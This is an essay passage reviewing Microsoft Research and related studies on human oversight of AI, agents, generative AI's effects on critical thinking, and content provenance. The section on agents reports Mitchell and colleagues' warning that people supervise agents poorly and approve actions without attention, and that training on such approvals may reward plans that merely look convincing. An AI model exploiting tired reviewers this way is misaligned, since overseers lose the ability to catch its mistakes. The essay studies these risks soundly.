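Well-being is a reason to keep people involved even if the machine never fails. Sellen and Horvitz draw on the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who found that people are happiest when absorbed in tasks that stretch their abilities. This is a good argument against having a surgeon or a programmer only monitor a machine, but a weak one for keeping people involved in expense claims. Sellen and Horvitz make some allowance for this in the published version, where they write that people may prefer automation without detailed oversight when the stakes are low and they understand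 what the AI will do.

### What human authority rests on

Sellen and Horvitz concede that human oversight does not always lead to better outcomes. They cite Grove and Meehl (1996), who compared expert judgement with mechanical prediction, to argue that machines may be more accurate at some predictions and diagnoses. Human authority then rests on accountability, because somebody has to answer for the decision, make sure that it draws on the best information, and think through its consequences.

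This is a reason for someone to answer for the result, but not obviously a reason to let that person overrule a more accurate machine. A patient with the wrong diagnosis gains little from knowing whom to blame. The argument is stronger when the person has information the machine lacks. Sellen's example at Lancaster was an MS patient with one arm, a case that calls for human judgement because a system trained on other patients may handle it badly. How often such cases arise is an empirical question, and the answer will change as machines take in more context. Treatment choices also depend on what the patient values, which a more accurate diagnosis cannot settle. But if the person in charge has neither better information nor real control, people will again take the blame for systems they could not correct, which is the problem Sellen and Horvitz began with.

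### A co-pilot or a better aircraft

Mark Weiser, who led the computer science laboratory at Xerox PARC, had objected to the co-pilot metaphor three decades earlier. In slides for a 1992 talk, *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?*, he compared two ways of helping a pilot avoid other aircraft. A computerised co-pilot would call out "collision, collision, go right and down". Weiser preferred a cockpit that showed the surrounding airspace all the time, so that a pilot would no more fly into another plane than walk into a wall. He also disliked the idea of the computer as an English butler, because it kept the computer in the foreground and he thought the best technology goes unnoticed.

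Geoffrey Litt revived the objection in *Enough AI copilots! We need AI HUDs* (2025). A HUD, or head-up display, overlays information such as altitude on the pilot's view through the windscreen. Litt gives the example of a spell checker, which underlines a word and lets the writer decide what to do. He also described using AI to build a display of how his program was behaving instead of asking it to fix a bug, which helped him understand the program and notice other problems.

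The Whereabouts Clock similarly showed where people were and let their families decide what that meant. People who use such a display keep their skills and know what is going on because they still do the task themselves, but the display doesn't spare them the work. Weiser conceded that an agent is better for some things, such as filtering information, and Litt would hand routine, predictable work to one. Sellen and Horvitz also hold up the spell checker as a model. The disagreement is mostly about which kind of help designers should think of first.

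Microsoft has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells products named Copilot. Huizinga brought this up on the company's podcast and suggested that the word calms fears that AI would be the pilot. Sellen replied that she liked the metaphor for that reason, since the pilot has the final say. Her employer's interest does not make the argument wrong, and much of the paper warns against relying too much on such products. But the name may lead people to expect more control than they have, just as Siri's jokes led them to expect more intelligence than it had.

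### Agents that work alone

The co-pilot metaphor fits AI agents worst. These systems carry out long series of actions without a person directing each step, and someone who leaves one to work for hours becomes a monitor, the role that Sellen and Horvitz say people perform badly. Stepping in more often would use up the time the agent was supposed to save.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising agents also makes people worse at supervising them. Agents produce plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can review them, and ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. As people get less practice at the underlying work, they become less able to spot mistakes. If developers then train the system on those approvals, they may reward plans that look convincing to a tired reader.

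Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. The difference is real, but it does not show that people cannot adapt. Much of the evidence in their position paper comes from users' own reports, early studies and research on older kinds of automation. They present the training problem as a possibility and do not claim to have observed it.

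Their remedies are more specific than Sellen and Horvitz's. Users could record their own judgement before they see the agent's, and review finished units of work instead of approving every step. Employers could rotate staff, have them regularly do the work without AI, and plant known errors in an agent's output to measure whether reviewers catch them. Planted errors would also train reviewers, roughly as simulator faults train pilots. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

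## Studies of generative AI: thinking, skill and trust in content

Sellen and Horvitz had left open the question of how handing work to AI affects people's thinking. Microsoft's AI, Cognition and the Economy initiative (AICE) took up this question. Its researchers came from several disciplines and studied how generative AI (AI that produces text, images, code or other content on request) affects thinking, working practices and the labour market. Sellen's lab did some of this research.

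Sellen told Huizinga in 2024 that most studies of AI at work measured how fast people finished a task or how good the result was, but she wanted to know how using AI affected the people themselves. Many people work out what they think by writing, and someone who asks a machine for the text has to explain what they want and then evaluate the result. Sellen asked how deeply such a person would understand the subject, and whether people who stopped writing would get worse at spotting the machine's mistakes. She pointed out that schools still teach arithmetic because someone using a calculator has to know whether the answer is roughly right, but she did not know what the equivalent basics would be for AI. She also thought that good design could help people think more deeply.

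Sellen's questions about understanding and skill need different evidence. An afternoon's experiment can show whether people understand a report less well when AI drafts it, but researchers would have to follow people for months or years to find out whether they become worse at writing or judging reports.

### Asking an AI to write an email

Sellen and six co-authors described the mental work that AI leaves to its users in terms of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Their paper, *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2024), compared the user to a manager who has to know what the team should achieve, divide the work into tasks, judge the results, and decide whether to delegate at all.

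Several of their examples concern e-mail. Suppose an employee wants to tell new colleagues how a project is going. Writing the message by hand, the employee may discover halfway through that the point is to get feedback. To have an AI draft it, the employee needs to know this beforehand and turn it into instructions: explain the status of the project, then ask for comments.

The employee then has to judge the draft, which takes a realistic sense of their own abilities. Someone who underrates their writing may accept a message that is too formal for the new colleagues, while someone who overrates it may rewrite a good one. People also tend to think less about text that is easy to read, as AI drafts usually are. If the draft is wrong, the employee has to work out whether the request caused the problem and try a different approach.

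To decide whether to use AI at all, the employee also needs to know how well they would write the message themselves, and how long they would spend writing instructions and checking the output. Using AI may not be worth the effort for a two-line reply.

Tankelevitch and colleagues propose two remedies. Designers could help users with their own thinking, for instance by prompting them to state what the e-mail should achieve before the software drafts it. They could also make the software less demanding by having it explain its output, mark where that output is uncertain, or offer settings instead of a blank text box. These remedies can conflict, because answering questions about one's goals takes effort. Explanations may also fail to help. In *Material for Thought* (2026), Andersson and Elmqvist cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to agree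 with an AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct.

The metacognition paper draws on psychology and existing studies of AI users to explain why people have trouble with AI, but it reports no new experiment. Its framework is broad enough to describe almost any difficulty with AI after the fact, so the test is whether software based on it helps people. Psychologists also disagree about whether metacognitive skill carries over from one field to another. If it does not, someone who learns to judge AI-written emails may be no better at judging an AI-written budget.

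### What workers reported about their own thinking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. Several of Sellen's colleagues co-wrote the paper, but she did not. The survey covered 319 professionals in various industries, according to *Tools for Thought* (2024), the page of a Microsoft Research project on AI that helps people think. The workers themselves reported how much effort and critical thinking they put into tasks they did with AI, and how confident they were in the AI and in themselves.

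Workers more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those more confident in their own abilities reported more. Workers described a shift from doing tasks to overseeing and integrating the AI's output. Some lacked the time or knowledge to evaluate it, or did not realise when it needed a closer look.

The survey cannot show that AI weakens thinking, because participants were surveyed only once and there is no measure of how carefully they thought before they began using AI. The link with confidence has several possible explanations. Trust in the AI may lead people to check less, but people may also trust it most on tasks where it seldom makes mistakes. Workers who know their field well are likely to be confident and to find more to correct, whatever AI does to their thinking. People who think highly of their own abilities may also give themselves more credit for critical thinking.

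In the blog post *Rethinking AI in Knowledge Work*, Sarkar, Rintel and colleagues say the team's survey research suggests that people review AI output less critically when they think little is at stake and more thoroughly when the stakes are higher. This is a sensible use of attention, provided that people can tell which tasks matter, so less effort is not always a loss. They acknowledge that research on AI and thinking has produced mixed results, but they also write that studies "show" AI can lead workers to put less effort into critical thinking, when the survey shows only that workers reported this.

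### Experiments on learning and ideas

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers decide who uses AI. In experiments that Microsoft Research describes, students studied with a language model, by taking notes, or with both. Taking notes led to better comprehension and long-term retention than using the model alone, and students who did both kept some of the benefit while staying engaged. This bears directly on Sellen's question about understanding. However, the difference could reflect the benefits of taking notes rather than any harm from using AI, since students who only read the text might have done no better than those who used the model.

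Prior knowledge also seems to affect how much AI helps. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Bo and colleagues of students who used AI to debug machine-learning code. Students who already understood the problem asked specific questions and did better. Those who did not asked open-ended questions, and the AI's answers led them to try unproductive approaches. If this holds more widely, the people most likely to depend on AI will benefit least from it.

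Sellen also helped study how students use AI outside experiments. For *The New Calculator?*, Simkute, Kewenig, Sellen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 students and 11 educators at two British universities. Students used AI to summarise material, generate examples and explore topics, but worried about plagiarism, dependence and losing skills. The educators disagreed about how to change their assessments. Finding out whether students' skills are declining would require testing them over time, not just interviewing them.

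Other experiments have looked at the range of ideas people produce. Sarkar (2024), in *Intention Is All You Need*, collected evidence that AI makes people's work more alike, an effect he calls mechanised convergence. Doshi and Hauser studied 293 people writing short stories and found that even one AI suggestion made their stories more similar. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave tasks to 758 consultants. Most of those with ChatGPT kept about 90 percent of its response in the work they submitted, and their ideas varied less than those of consultants without it. These experiments are stronger evidence than a survey, but they don't show whether people who use AI become less able to think of different ideas themselves.

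In April 2025, 56 researchers and designers met in Yokohama for a workshop on AI and thought. The effects of long-term use were still an open question. Tankelevitch and colleagues, who wrote up the discussion, also called for experiments on which features of AI output affect critical thinking. The story and consulting experiments date from 2023, and models have improved a great deal since, so the effects may differ now.

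### AI that raises objections

Sarkar has argued that AI should sometimes act as a critic or provocateur, which might help if smooth answers discourage thought. In one Tools for Thought trial, 24 people drew up shortlists with help from an AI, and some of them saw short "provocations" attached to its suggestions, which challenged them to think again. According to Microsoft Research, these people evaluated, questioned and changed the suggestions more, and their shortlists varied more. The variety suggests that they did not simply copy the AI, but it does not show that they chose better, since doubting good suggestions can make a shortlist worse.

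Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring the quality of decisions in *AI, help me think—but for myself*, which Sellen did not co-write. They compared two assistants in a simulated investment task with 21 people. RecommendAI gave participants suggestions. ExtendAI asked them to explain their reasoning first, then commented on it. Mitchell and colleagues similarly advise people to record their judgement before they see an agent's. With ExtendAI, participants built more diversified portfolios and felt better supported in their reasoning, but it took more effort. RecommendAI gave them more new ideas, but these often did not fit their thinking. Diversification usually reduces risk, so the more diversified portfolios are some evidence of better decisions, though from a small group in a simulation.

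Another prototype, Promptions, generates buttons and tick-boxes to suit each request, so that the user can adjust the answer without rewriting the prompt. In a study of controls of this kind, 16 people found it easier to give the AI context and felt more in control than with a fixed set of options. But the controls also took more mental effort and were less predictable.

People may not want software that makes them think. When the team tested two ways of keeping meetings on track, the 15 professionals who took part welcomed a quiet visual display but found pop-up questions socially disruptive, even though the questions worked. Andersson and Elmqvist cite a similar result from Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who tried several ways of forcing people to think before accepting an AI's advice. The most effective methods were also the least popular. A company that judges its products by user satisfaction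 will therefore be tempted to remove the most effective interruptions.

Andersson and Elmqvist, of Aarhus University, would rather make the effort part of the task. In Loom, their tool for writers, an author invents characters, watches AI agents play them, and introduces a new event when the story becomes too harmonious. They report no trial of Loom, but they cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came in tasks where people chose between options. There were gains in tasks where people created something, but these made up only about a tenth of the total. People using the shortlisting and investment prototypes may therefore think harder about a decision and still do worse than an AI that is better at it.

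### People-Centric AI

Tools for Thought is now part of People-Centric AI, a programme at the Cambridge lab under Katja Hofmann and the psychologist Siân Lindley. The programme was new when it held a workshop in March 2026, according to Microsoft Research's *People-Centric AI Workshop* (2026). Yvonne Rogers, who had edited *Being Human* with Sellen, gave a talk there called "Out of Our Minds: What is AI Doing to Us?"

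The programme's stated aims are to enable human agency and skill, support creativity and collaboration, and ensure that AI represents people fairly. Microsoft Research defines success as AI that empowers everyone "while preserving and enhancing human capability and connection". The researchers build models and study the people who use them. They also work with product teams, including Xbox.

Their nine listed projects include Game Intelligence, which develops AI for people who make video games. Project Volano lets communities decide how AI-generated media should depict them, and Teachable AI Experiences helps communities influence the models themselves. Another project evaluates how people and AI work together. According to Microsoft Research's *Siân Lindley*, Lindley also leads Project Ensemble, which builds tools to help people and AI agents keep a shared understanding during long pieces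 of work. The project responds to the difficulty of supervising agents that work alone.

The programme's description includes no measure of human capability. Without one, its researchers could show that people like a product or work faster with it, but not whether those people have kept their skills.

### Where digital content came from

According to Microsoft Research, Sellen's own research now focuses on helping people find out the provenance of digital content. Provenance is the content's origin and history, such as which camera took a photograph and how somebody later edited it. Sellen and Horvitz belong to the Cambridge-based team behind Microsoft Research's *Project Provenance* (2026).

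Microsoft helped found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which sets a standard for recording this information. A camera or program attaches the record to the file and adds a cryptographic signature. If anyone tampers with the record, software can detect the change because the signature no longer matches.

Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that a valid record does not prove that the content is true. Horvitz co-wrote this Microsoft report, but Sellen did not. A properly signed video can show a staged scene, so viewers still have to decide whether to trust whoever signed it. Attackers could also misuse the labels, for example by making a trivial AI edit to a genuine photograph so that people dismiss the whole picture as fake. Young and colleagues suggest showing which parts of a picture were edited and giving the public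 only high-confidence results. They also call for research on how people interpret these signals.

Project Provenance addresses that question. Its page lists earlier Microsoft work on provenance indicators but no user study by the current team. Two research fellows joined the project in 2026, according to Microsoft Research. Dilrukshi Gamage is working on tools that help people understand AI-modified media, and Gabrielle Péloquin-Skulski is studying labels for different degrees of AI involvement.

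Other researchers have already studied how the public responds to labels. In five focus groups for *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2026), people considered AI labels helpful but were wary of how they would work in practice. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* (2026) reported that the labels had this effect in an online experiment with more than 6,000 people. More trust is an improvement only where the news deserves it, so to learn whether labels improve judgement, researchers would need to show people both honest and misleading pictures and see whether the labels help them tell the difference.

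The project has also produced two hand-drawn emblems that people can put on their work, labelled "100% human crafted" and "co-created with AI". Anyone can download them, so readers have to trust that the user chose the right one. People could choose the wrong one in good faith. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people produce ideas with and without AI. A week later, participants misremembered which ideas they had produced with its help. A reader who sees the "co-created with AI" emblem also cannot tell whether the AI corrected the spelling or wrote most of the text.
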